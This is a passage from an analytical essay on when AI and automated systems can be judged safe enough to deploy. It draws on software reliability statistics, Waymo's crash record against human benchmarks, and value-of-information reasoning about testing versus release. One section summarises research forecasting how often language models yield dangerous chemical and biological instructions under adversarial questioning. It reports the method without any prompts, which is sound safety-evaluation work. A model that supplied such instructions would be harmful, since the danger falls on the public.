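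The RotaTeq researchers knew which harm to look for, roughly how often RotaShield had caused it, and how often it occurred without vaccination. The developer of a new AI system may know none of these things.

### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. A common requirement for the most critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure from each critical system, and each aircraft has many.

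In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, so a tester running a single copy would wait about 1.14 million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be about 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

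Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by asking what someone with no prior opinion should believe after watching software run for t₀ hours without failure. The chance that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, there is an even chance that it lasts another 1,000 and about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it lasts a million.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed a military-style command system that, after 40 failures, had been tested for 22 times as long as the average time to failure it had reached by then. After 130 failures, it had been tested for 70 times as long as the average it had reached. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

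Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing. But they pointed out that this leaves doubt about whether the simulator and the program that checks the answers are correct. They also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which no claim could be credible. The failure rate anyone can credibly claim depends on the system and the evidence available.

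The risk of rare failures is harder to estimate for AI systems than for flight software. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that even in aviation, a one-in-a-billion failure rate is a target for the safety argument, not a measured result. Alignment researchers can't calculate whether an AI system meets such a target, because they lack past failure rates, a stable system and a workable list of the ways it might fail.

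One practical response is to rely less on the software. Under British guidelines for nuclear power in the early 1990s, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so a plant that had to be safer than that needed a separate safeguard. A screening service can similarly keep a radiologist to read the riskiest images without seeing the software's output.

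### Adding what engineers already know

A clean test record is seldom the only evidence. Engineers may have checked part of the design by other means, and a method called conservative Bayesian inference lets them count this evidence without claiming to know more than they do. The engineer states one limited belief, and the method finds the most pessimistic set of beliefs compatible with it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version of the method, and *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends it.

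*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to RAND's figures. Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident, before any road test, that their cars are at least 100 times safer than human drivers. On the most pessimistic reading, there is a 90 per cent chance that the cars are exactly 100 times safer and a 10 per cent chance that they are very slightly worse than human drivers. The odds that the cars are safer start at 9 to 1, and 95 per cent confidence requires 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to roughly double the odds. That takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the engineers start with only 10 per cent confidence, the clean miles must multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million.

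Most of the saving comes from the starting belief, so the engineers must be able to defend it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could rest on a simple back-up system that stops the car safely and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A good track record is harder to rely on. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone with no prior opinion who has seen a development method succeed n times out of n, which puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90 per cent therefore takes eight earlier systems that all met the same goal, and checking that they did would itself take a great many miles.

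The method also helps with the dispute between Slotkin and Koopman over software updates. Suppose the first version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If engineers are 99 per cent confident that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more. If they are 80 per cent confident, it needs about 170 million. This is more than the first version needed because the engineers had strong grounds for thinking that the first version was extremely safe, but have only a weaker belief that the second is no worse. Koopman's advice to reset the odometer is therefore roughly right for an update that nobody can vouch for, but too strict for one whose effects engineers understand well.

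### Forecasting from the worst test results

A language model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times may comply on the thousandth. Testers can measure how close each refusal came to being a failure, a kind of evidence that cars do not provide.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to predict failures that had not yet appeared. For each test question, they estimated the probability p that the model would give a specified bad answer and converted it into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score should fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against that score. They fitted this line to the ten highest-scoring questions and extended it to estimate the highest score among many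 thousands more.

They tried this mainly on Anthropic models from 2024, with questions meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual result 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when they went from 900 questions to 90,000. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

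This is impressive for events that never appeared in the tests, but a factor of ten is a wide margin. If the forecast is one in a thousand, the true rate could be one in a hundred, and some forecasts missed by more. Jones and colleagues took their test questions and later questions from the same source, and did not study users who change their approach after a refusal or uses that nobody had tried during testing. Most of their tests measured the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although a smaller experiment that counted any answer with a telltale keyword also gave good forecasts.

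Their work also shows that a low risk per question can add up to a high overall risk. If every question has a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, a million questions have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. Tail forecasting suits this kind of danger, in which a known bad behaviour becomes likely because so many questions are asked, but it cannot forecast a behaviour that nobody thought to define.

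### One flaw in every copy

Engineers protect aircraft against worn-out parts by fitting three of the same part and using the majority output. If each part fails once in a million uses and the failures are independent, two fail together about three times in a trillion uses. Some engineers hoped for the same benefit from software written by separate teams.

In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, running 27 versions on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so when one team's program fails on an input, another's is more likely to fail on it too.

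Copies of one AI system don't have separate authors, and a single flaw can make many of them fail together. The rule of three is less reliable for these common-cause failures because a large number of uses may provide very little evidence about them.

Suppose that all the hospitals in a country use one AI system to set drug doses. Dosing errors used to kill 100 people a year and now kill 20. But each year there is also a chance q that a faulty update reaches every hospital overnight and kills 10,000. The expected number of deaths per year is

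20 + 10,000q,

which is below the old figure of 100 only if q is less than 80/10,000, or 0.8 per cent. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher q from experience alone takes 3/0.008, or about 375 years without such an event. Adding hospitals does not help. A thousand hospitals in one year provide one year of evidence about an event that would strike them all at once.

A good record could therefore be badly misleading. If q were 5 per cent, the system would cause an average of 520 deaths a year, five times as many as before. Yet it would have a 60 per cent chance of getting through its first ten years without the disaster, in which case it would appear to have saved 800 lives. Ten years without the disaster rule out only a yearly chance above about 26 per cent.

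Experts could agree about every death on record and still disagree about whether to use the system. An expert who puts q at 0.1 per cent expects 30 deaths a year and would deploy it, while one who puts q at 3 per cent expects 320 and would not. Equipoise can therefore persist after the system has clearly improved average performance, and no trial of reasonable length could settle the disagreement.

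### Which fears should count?

The same arithmetic can be used to block any deployment, because however good the evidence gets, a critic can imagine a worse event. If the imagined event kills a million people instead of 10,000, the break-even chance falls to 0.008 per cent a year, and it would take 37,500 years without such an event to rule out a higher chance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* describes a safety-first view that treats any catastrophic failure rate above zero as unacceptable until exhaustive analysis shows otherwise. Testing can never show that a rate is zero, so a regulator who took this view literally would have to rely entirely on the analysis, and would have no obvious point at which to call it exhaustive.

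A fair rule is that anyone who cites a possible catastrophe as a reason to wait should offer either a mechanism or a precedent. RotaShield was a precedent, because scientists reviewing the evidence in 2001 had good evidence that the vaccine caused bowel obstructions, which was reason enough to test the next vaccine for the same harm, although they still didn't know how it caused them. The faulty update is a mechanism, even if no hospital has ever had one.

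A critic who fears a catastrophic failure doesn't need to identify the bug that would cause it. Littlewood and Strigini stress that software failures come from unusual combinations of events, and a critic can hardly describe one that the designers missed. The critic needs only to show that a bug could do damage on the feared scale, because every hospital runs the same software, updates it at the same time and has no one checking the doses. If the hospitals used different systems and pharmacists checked every prescription, an unforeseen fault would be more likely to harm only a few patients before somebody noticed.

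Once a critic explains how a failure could happen, engineers can guard against it without waiting 375 years. The hospitals could install each update in 1 per cent of wards for a week before the rest. If the flaw showed itself within that week, it would kill about 100 people instead of 10,000, and the system would break even at a yearly chance of such a failure of 80 per cent instead of 0.8 per cent. This precaution would miss a flaw that stayed hidden until a later date. A separate, much simpler program that refuses any dose above a fixed maximum would stop many of the errors from such a flaw, and engineers could test it far more thoroughly than the AI system. It would not stop a fatally low dose, so a critic who could explain how the system might withhold insulin from thousands of patients at once would still have a good reason to ask for more.

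## Is it already wrong to hold back self-driving cars?

Waymo's robotaxis are the best real case for trying the equipoise test. The company publishes its mileage and crashes, and outside researchers have now made their own comparison with human drivers.

### The record

Waymo (2025) reported that its cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver up to June of that year. It said they had 91 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 80 per cent fewer involving any injury. Slotkin's essay relied on these figures, but they came from the company, and Liu told Zipper that he had not seen any "unbiased, transparent analysis" of self-driving cars' safety.

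In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which compared the crash rates of driverless Waymos and human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The Waymos covered about 50 million miles and had 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 per cent lower. The crash reports came from a federal database, but only Waymo could supply its mileage.

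The results varied between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3 per cent higher, based on two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure, and the study's data support this. Human drivers in San Francisco had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, close to the 1.33 in Phoenix, but only 2.40 crashes of all kinds, compared with 4.63 in Phoenix. Police in San Francisco apparently record fewer minor collisions, which lowers the recorded crash rate for human drivers. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was between 76 and 81 per cent lower than the human rate in all three of the larger cities, though it had only 14 such crashes.

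In September 2026, Waymo (2026) updated its total to 271 million miles, now including Atlanta. The cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death.

### How the human benchmark is built

These percentages depend on a human crash rate for the same kind of driving, which nobody measures directly. Waymo starts with state crash records and mileage for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It then raises the injury rate because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. If police records include only 68 of every 100 injury crashes, the true rate is about 1.47 times the recorded one (1/0.68).

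Finally, Waymo weights the human rate by where its own cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 6 downtown, and do 90% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average is 2.4, but the fair comparison for a fleet that does half its driving downtown is 4.

Each adjustment is reasonable, but the 82 per cent figure depends partly on them. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction falls to 74 per cent. The weighting matters more, especially in San Francisco, where Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 for the wider urban area, or 1.87 after the same correction. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo's benchmark predicts, so using 1.87 instead of 6.71 would lower the overall reduction to about 71 per cent. Using uncorrected rates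 everywhere, with 1.27 for San Francisco, would lower it to about 57 per cent. That is still a large reduction, and it is an underestimate because Waymo must report every alleged injury and human drivers do not.

Teoh and colleagues took the opposite approach to unreported crashes. They left the human figures alone and removed the automated cars' trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. They read descriptions of 736 crashes from several companies and kept the 22 per cent that a reasonable person would have reported or might have reported. This judgment is subjective, but they counted every uncertain case against the cars. They estimated 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is almost the same as Waymo's estimate.

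### Roads, empty seats and new software

Liu's main objection is that Waymos have mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Both comparisons also exclude human driving on freeways, but nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 or below, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones. Neither the Waymo data nor the human data include much snow. The time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo, because 41 per cent of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 per cent of human crashes, and night driving is generally more dangerous. So the results apply to ordinary streets in warm cities, and a regulator in Minneapolis would need other evidence about winter.

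Koopman points out that about half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven with nobody in the car, so there are no occupants to injure. In the IIHS data, 33 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved occupied cars, and 15 of those caused an injury or had an unknown outcome. The same was true of 6 of the 31 crashes with empty cars. If that share had been as high for empty cars as for occupied ones, the total of such crashes would have risen from 21 to about 29, and the reduction would have fallen from 75 to 66 per cent. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on who is inside, fell by 82 per cent.

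Koopman's other worry, that each software update makes the old record less relevant, is now easier to answer for injuries. An earlier version of Waymo's page covers the 170.7 million miles driven to December 2025. Subtracting those figures from the latest ones leaves about 100 million miles driven in the first half of 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 361 injury crashes and Waymo had about 64, which is again 82 per cent fewer. The data from those six months alone therefore support the same conclusion, unless there was a major update during that time and the combined figures hide a worse version among better ones.

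Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, argues that nobody can judge the cars without knowing how much help they get from remote staff. Waymo answers that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. The crash record used for a release decision already reflects that help, just as a trial of mammogram software includes the radiologists who use it. But the record would be a poor guide to future safety if Waymo later had each remote employee look after many more cars.

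The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this average does not by itself make a car "safe". Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against drivers of recent cars, a safer group than drivers in general. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury. Old cars therefore cannot explain the gap, but the study doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a sober and attentive driver.

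### Failures that the crash figures miss

Slotkin said that a software update can quickly fix a robot's mistake, and gave the example of Waymos that drove past stopped school buses. That fix may not have worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo said it had fully installed the corrected software by 17 November 2025, but most of the reported incidents happened after that date. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the recall worked, in an inquiry that covers 2,895 vehicles.

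Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so these incidents don't affect its crash rate. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, told Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the cars by data from millions of miles rather than "a single viral video". That is good advice for judging how often the cars crash, but it is less useful for judging how they behave around school buses, because a car that passes them illegally might travel many millions of miles before a child steps out in front of it.

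Other failures follow a similar pattern. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reports a recall after cars drove past ramp closures into construction zones. Zipper describes a Waymo that drove through a police stop where officers had their guns drawn, and many others that froze at junctions when a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* mentions a car that blocked an ambulance in Austin. A delay like that could kill a patient without being counted as a crash.

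Even some crashes fall outside the comparison. Police records do not count a vehicle that made no contact in a crash, so Waymo leaves such cases out of its own total to make the two comparable. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes one such crash from October 2025. A Waymo that was not cleared for freeways drove onto one by mistake and stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain.

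Such cases seem to be rare. That crash was one of 78 serious ones between August 2025 and March 2026 that Understanding AI reviewed, and someone hit the Waymo in all but one of the others. In 48 of the 78, another vehicle ran into the back of it. Waymo's figures still show 48 per cent fewer front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which counts against the idea that hesitant self-driving cars cause other people to crash. The reduction is smaller than for other common types of crash, perhaps because a careful car can do little about the driver behind it.

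### Injuries are settled, deaths are not

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million miles, according to Zipper. One was a seven-car crash in San Francisco. The other, which Boing Boing (2025) dates to 14 September 2025, was in Tempe, Arizona. A motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and a second car then hit the rider and drove off. Waymo was not directly responsible for either crash, but both should be counted because the human figures also include drivers who were not to blame.

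Waymo doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, but its percentages imply that it had three crashes involving serious injury or death in all 271 million miles, so at most three were fatal unless a police report is missing. These figures exclude a later death in Dallas in August, when a car knocked a man into a Waymo (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car*, 2026).

People usually judge these numbers against the national death rate. By the rule of three, even a record of no deaths in 271 million miles would leave a rate of up to 1.1 per 100 million miles plausible, which is about the American average. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that the company would need about 20 years without a death, at 50,000 rides a week, to show that it matched that average. The fleet has since grown so much that it has almost covered the necessary distance, but not without deaths.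 The Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles is worse than the average of one death per 80 million.

Raifman's comparison is biased against Waymo. When two human drivers collide and one person dies, the national rate counts that death against both vehicles' mileage, whereas Raifman's method counts a death in a collision between a Waymo and a human driver against Waymo's mileage alone. A like-for-like comparison would use the rate at which human drivers are involved in fatal crashes. The IIHS data show 4,895 such involvements in about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

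The rule of three extends to records that include some failures. For two crashes, the limit is the average count m at which chance would produce two or fewer only 5 per cent of the time:

e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05,

which gives m = 6.3. For three crashes the limit is 7.8. The same method gives a limit for each level of severity.

| Outcome over 271 million miles | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Highest average still plausible for Waymo |
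|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 207 |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 96 |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 7.8 |
| Death | about 6 | 2 or 3 | 6.3 or 7.8 |

Waymo's injury count is about 26 standard errors below the human benchmark, far beyond the threshold in any trial's stopping rule. Chance cannot explain the gap, and the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to remove it. Equipoise about injuries no longer holds, because no open-minded expert could still expect human drivers on these streets to injure fewer people per mile.

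The best guess is that the cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but the upper limit for deaths is slightly above what one would expect from human drivers, so the record doesn't rule out an equal rate. The benchmark for deaths is also rougher, because nobody has weighted it for the slower streets where Waymos drive and where fatal crashes are probably rarer. Waymo agrees that its cars have not driven far enough to judge deaths.

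There is also weak evidence that deaths have fallen less than serious injuries. If both had fallen by 95 per cent, Waymo would have expected about 0.3 fatal crashes, and the chance of two or more would have been only 4 per cent. This may be bad luck, but in Tempe the car was hit from behind, and its caution does least to prevent that kind of crash. In Waymo's simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Those results are encouraging, but they depend on the company's own simulator.

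The statistical answer could soon change, because with three fatal crashes the limit would fall below the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million at about 350 million miles, which the fleet should reach around the end of 2026. But Waymo updates its figures several times a year, and anyone who checks each update until the result becomes significant will run into the problem that Pocock described. Experts who want to judge the cars by deaths should therefore choose their threshold now. Zipper reports that Koopman more recently suggested about 2 billion miles, which would take more than eight years at the present pace.

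### Does doubt about deaths keep the question open?

A city has to decide about the whole service, so it must weigh what is known about injuries against what is unknown about deaths. In the worst case the table allows, Waymo has 2.9 crashes involving serious injury or death per 100 million miles, and all of them are fatal. That would be about 0.7 more fatal crashes than human drivers have, but about 19 fewer crashes with serious but non-fatal injuries. Few experts would prefer human drivers, because they would have to expect something close to this worst case and also think one extra fatal crash is worse than almost thirty crashes with serious injuries. Equipoise about deaths can therefore persist after equipoise about whether to allow the service has ended.

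People outside the cars seem to benefit too. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an estimated 93 for human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with an estimated 65. Teoh and colleagues found a cyclist crash rate 19 per cent higher than that of human drivers, but their estimate is based on only three crashes and is compatible with anything from a large reduction to more than three times the human rate. Waymo's larger sample is better evidence, and it meets the stricter standard we owe bystanders.

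Zipper argues that robotaxis might fail to reduce deaths overall, because people will travel more if the rides are pleasant. Waymo replies that it would have to increase total driving by over 80 per cent to cause a net rise in crashes, but this is the wrong calculation, because the effect depends on which journeys the cars replace. Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and human drivers have 3.77, so the fleet reduces injuries as long as at least 18 per cent of its miles replace human driving. A ride that replaces a train journey or a walk adds some danger. A city worried about this could limit driving without passengers instead of banning the cars.

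The objection that there are cheaper ways to save lives bears on what self-driving cars should be compared with, since MacKay's rule compares a system with the best arrangement people could justly have. If a city halved injury crashes by human drivers through speed limits, better junctions and stricter enforcement, Waymo's present rate would still be 64 per cent lower than the reduced human rate. Waymo points out that private investors pay for its cars and that safer roads would help its cars too. So although cheaper remedies are a good reason to spend public money elsewhere, they are only a weak reason to keep robotaxis out.

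The size of the fleet is a better reason for caution. The cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If a faulty update made each of them a hundred times as likely as a human driver to be in a fatal crash, the fleet would have about one such crash a day until somebody stopped the cars. A fleet a hundred times larger would have about 130 a day. In April 2026, a failure shut down the Chinese company Apollo Go's robotaxis all over Wuhan, some of them on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed.

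So a city whose streets and weather resemble those of Phoenix or Los Angeles now needs a good reason to ban Waymo's service at its present scale, and doubt about whether the cars injure fewer people is no longer good enough. Unsolved problems with school buses and ambulances could justify conditions, such as keeping the cars away from schools at certain hours. Slotkin's call for rapid expansion goes beyond the evidence, because expansion would take the cars to new roads and climates and make any flaw they share much more dangerous.

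### Can one company's record vouch for another's?

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ended up on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over to the kerb. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and regulators concluded that the company had not been fully truthful about the crash. General Motors closed Cruise in December 2024.

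Waymo was running similar-looking cars in the same city at the time, but nobody could have learned from its record how a Cruise car would behave with a person underneath it. Cruise's own record was hard to interpret. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35 per cent of its reported crashes were serious enough that a person might have reported them to the police, compared with 18 per cent of Waymo's. The higher share could mean that Cruise's crashes were worse or that it had fewer trivial ones. They could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise didn't publish the mileage they needed.

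Evidence of a hazard carries over between companies much better than evidence of safety does. After the Cruise crash, every operator had reason to check whether its cars could detect a trapped person, much as vaccine makers had a known harm to look for after RotaShield. But guarding against one hazard may create another. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a collision. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, and stayed there for more than eight minutes.

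A good safety record is most likely to carry over to a new city when the same company runs the cars. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had 86 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over their first 5.4 million miles in Atlanta. The roads were new, but the company, the basic design and the safety checks were the same.

Tesla, whose robotaxi service started in Austin, uses a different system from Waymo's and publishes much less data. It reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026. But it removes the descriptions from its crash reports, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that no company except Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Suppose Tesla's cars had driven a million driverless miles without an injury crash. By the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as 3 injury crashes per million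 miles, barely below Waymo's benchmark of 3.25 for human drivers in Austin. Waymo's success shows that a driverless car can be much safer than a human driver, which is a good reason to let Tesla run careful tests. But until Tesla publishes its mileage and full crash reports, nobody outside the company can tell whether its cars are safer too.

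## When is waiting worth its cost?

Experts still have good reason to disagree about Tesla's cars, but a regulator can't tell from their disagreement how much possible benefit to give up to learn more. Decision theorists address that question with the value of information, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if people learn something first. They recommend waiting as long as the expected value of what people will learn exceeds the benefit they give up in the meantime.

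### A test that costs 80 lives

Suppose that the hospitals' dosing system saves 80 lives a year and will be obsolete in ten years. Instead of a yearly risk of a faulty update, suppose there is a single 5 per cent chance that the system contains a flaw that will kill 10,000 people at some point in those ten years. If the hospitals release it now, the average number of lives saved is

(10 × 80) − (0.05 × 10,000) = 300.

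The hospitals could instead test the system for a year, which means forgoing 80 lives. Suppose the test catches the flaw 60 per cent of the time and never condemns a sound system, and that the hospitals abandon the system if they find the flaw. There is a 3 per cent chance that they abandon it and a 97 per cent chance that they release it with nine years left. That 97 per cent includes a 2 per cent chance that the flaw is present and the test missed it. The average is now

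(0.97 × 720) − (0.02 × 10,000) = 498.

The test therefore saves 198 more lives than immediate release. A test would still save more lives than immediate release if it caught the flaw more than about 17 per cent of the time. A test that could never catch the flaw would only delay release by a year, reducing the lives saved from 300 to 220. The test that catches the flaw 60 per cent of the time would lose its advantage over immediate release if it wrongly flagged a sound system more than 29 per cent of the time.

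If a second year of testing caught 60 per cent of the flaws that the first year missed, the average would rise to 533. A third such year would lower it to 502, so the hospitals should stop after two. But the first year may already have caught everything that the testers' methods can catch, in which case a second year would lower the average to 421. Remaining doubt therefore doesn't justify another year of testing unless the testers have something new to try.

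Experts can disagree about whether to release the system and still agree about testing it. An expert who puts the chance of a flaw at 2 per cent expects immediate release to save 600 lives, while one who puts it at 10 per cent expects it to lead to 200 additional deaths. They are in equipoise between the system and current practice, yet both should prefer the one-year test, which the first should expect to save 631 lives and the second 277. If the second expert's estimate fell to 7 per cent, both would prefer immediate release to current practice and equipoise would end, but both should still want the test. Only an expert who put the chance below about 1.4 per cent should want immediate release, and one who put it above about 16 per cent should oppose release even after a clean test.

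These sums give equal weight to a death the flaw causes and a death the system would have prevented. Many people think the hospitals would be more responsible for the first kind. If deaths caused by the flaw count double, the total is −200 for immediate release and +298 for the test.

### The people still to come

In 1963 the statisticians Frank Anscombe and Theodore Colton each applied similar reasoning to clinical trials. They started from the patient horizon, N, the number of people who will receive one of two treatments before something better replaces both. In the trial, n people get each treatment, and the remaining N − 2n people then get whichever did better. Each pair of patients added to the trial gives one more person the worse treatment, but stopping too early may give it to all the remaining patients. Researchers should therefore collect more evidence when more people remain to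 be treated.

Anscombe derived an approximate rule under which researchers should stop when the one-sided p-value is at most n/N. This p-value is the chance that two equally good treatments would produce a lead at least this large in this direction.

At the second look in the imaginary mammogram trial, each arm had 40,000 women and the software led by 2.79 standard errors, a one-sided p-value of 0.0026. Suppose the service screens two million women a year. If it expects to use the software for five years, N is 10 million and the threshold is 0.004, so it should stop the trial. Over ten years, N doubles and the threshold falls to 0.002, so it should continue. Pocock's rule gives the same answer for either period, as does O'Brien and Fleming's, because neither depends on how many people the decision will affect.

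Anscombe's rule is hard to apply because nobody knows N. For AI it may be small, because developers replace their systems often. A year-long trial of a version that will be obsolete in eighteen months helps few people unless its results also apply to the next version. The rule also raises a moral problem. If N is large enough, it would keep a trial going after every open-minded expert had come to favour one arm, which Freedman's principle is meant to prevent.

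### Choices that cannot be undone

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why irreversible choices need special care. A government that waits to build on a natural area can still build later, but once it has built, it can't restore the area if it learns that the area was precious. Waiting therefore has an option value, which comes from being able to act on what people learn later. Comparing only the average outcomes of building now and building next year leaves this value out.

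In the hospital example, a planner who treats the test year only as a delay values it at 220 lives and releases the system at once. A planner who allows for the chance of finding the flaw values it at 498 lives. The difference of 278 lives is the option value.

Whether waiting is worth its cost depends on how much harm happens before anyone can react. Suppose the flaw would kill 100 people before the hospitals noticed it and switched the system off for good. Immediate release would be worth about 755 lives, more than the 684 from even a perfect one-year test. But knowing that a developer can withdraw its product isn't enough. Hospitals can remove software in a day, but that is too late if it has already killed 10,000 people.

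Delay can also do irreversible harm, which people can overlook when they reason about option value. Here, 80 people die during the test year. The hospitals should accept that loss because the test is likely to prevent a greater one. If the test could not change their decision, they would not have this reason to wait.

### Waiting for near-perfect cars

Regulators may delay a system mainly to let it improve, rather than to learn more about it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises *The Enemy of Good*, a study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives America would lose by holding back self-driving cars until they were nearly flawless. They modelled 500 possible futures. In one, the cars went on sale in 2020, when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver. They became about 90 per cent safer by 2035 and accounted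 for 80 per cent of miles driven after 40 years. By 2070 they had saved 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators required the cars to be nearly perfect, and they went on sale in 2040. People adopted them faster, but they had saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

Introducing autonomous vehicles early saved more lives in the short term in most of the futures considered. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* quotes the report's finding that the early policy saved more lives in the long term under every combination of conditions explored, even compared with waiting only until the cars were 75 per cent safer.

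This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but a weaker one against testing. The regulators in the 2040 scenario are waiting for the cars to improve, and nothing they learn in those twenty years could make them decide against release. The early policy also requires somebody to know that the cars are 10 per cent safer, which by Kalra's own earlier calculation would take billions of miles of driving. Kalra conceded that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also thought that public anger over one crash might halt the whole industry, so that the right policy was probably "somewhere in between". (Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, Nuro, which according to RAND had no influence on the study.)

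### Does time reveal the harm, or does use?

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) reached a far more cautious conclusion in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may be dangerous. If the danger appears, some industries will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the new technology once its yearly gain exceeds the product of four things: the chance that the technology is dangerous, the yearly chance that the danger, if real, appears, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the loss from being stuck.

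In their numerical example, the first three are 20, 5 and 50 per cent, which multiply to 0.5 per cent a year. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability of danger, from 20 per cent at the start to about 8 per cent after twenty years and 3 per cent after forty. More industries adopt the technology as that probability falls. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent.

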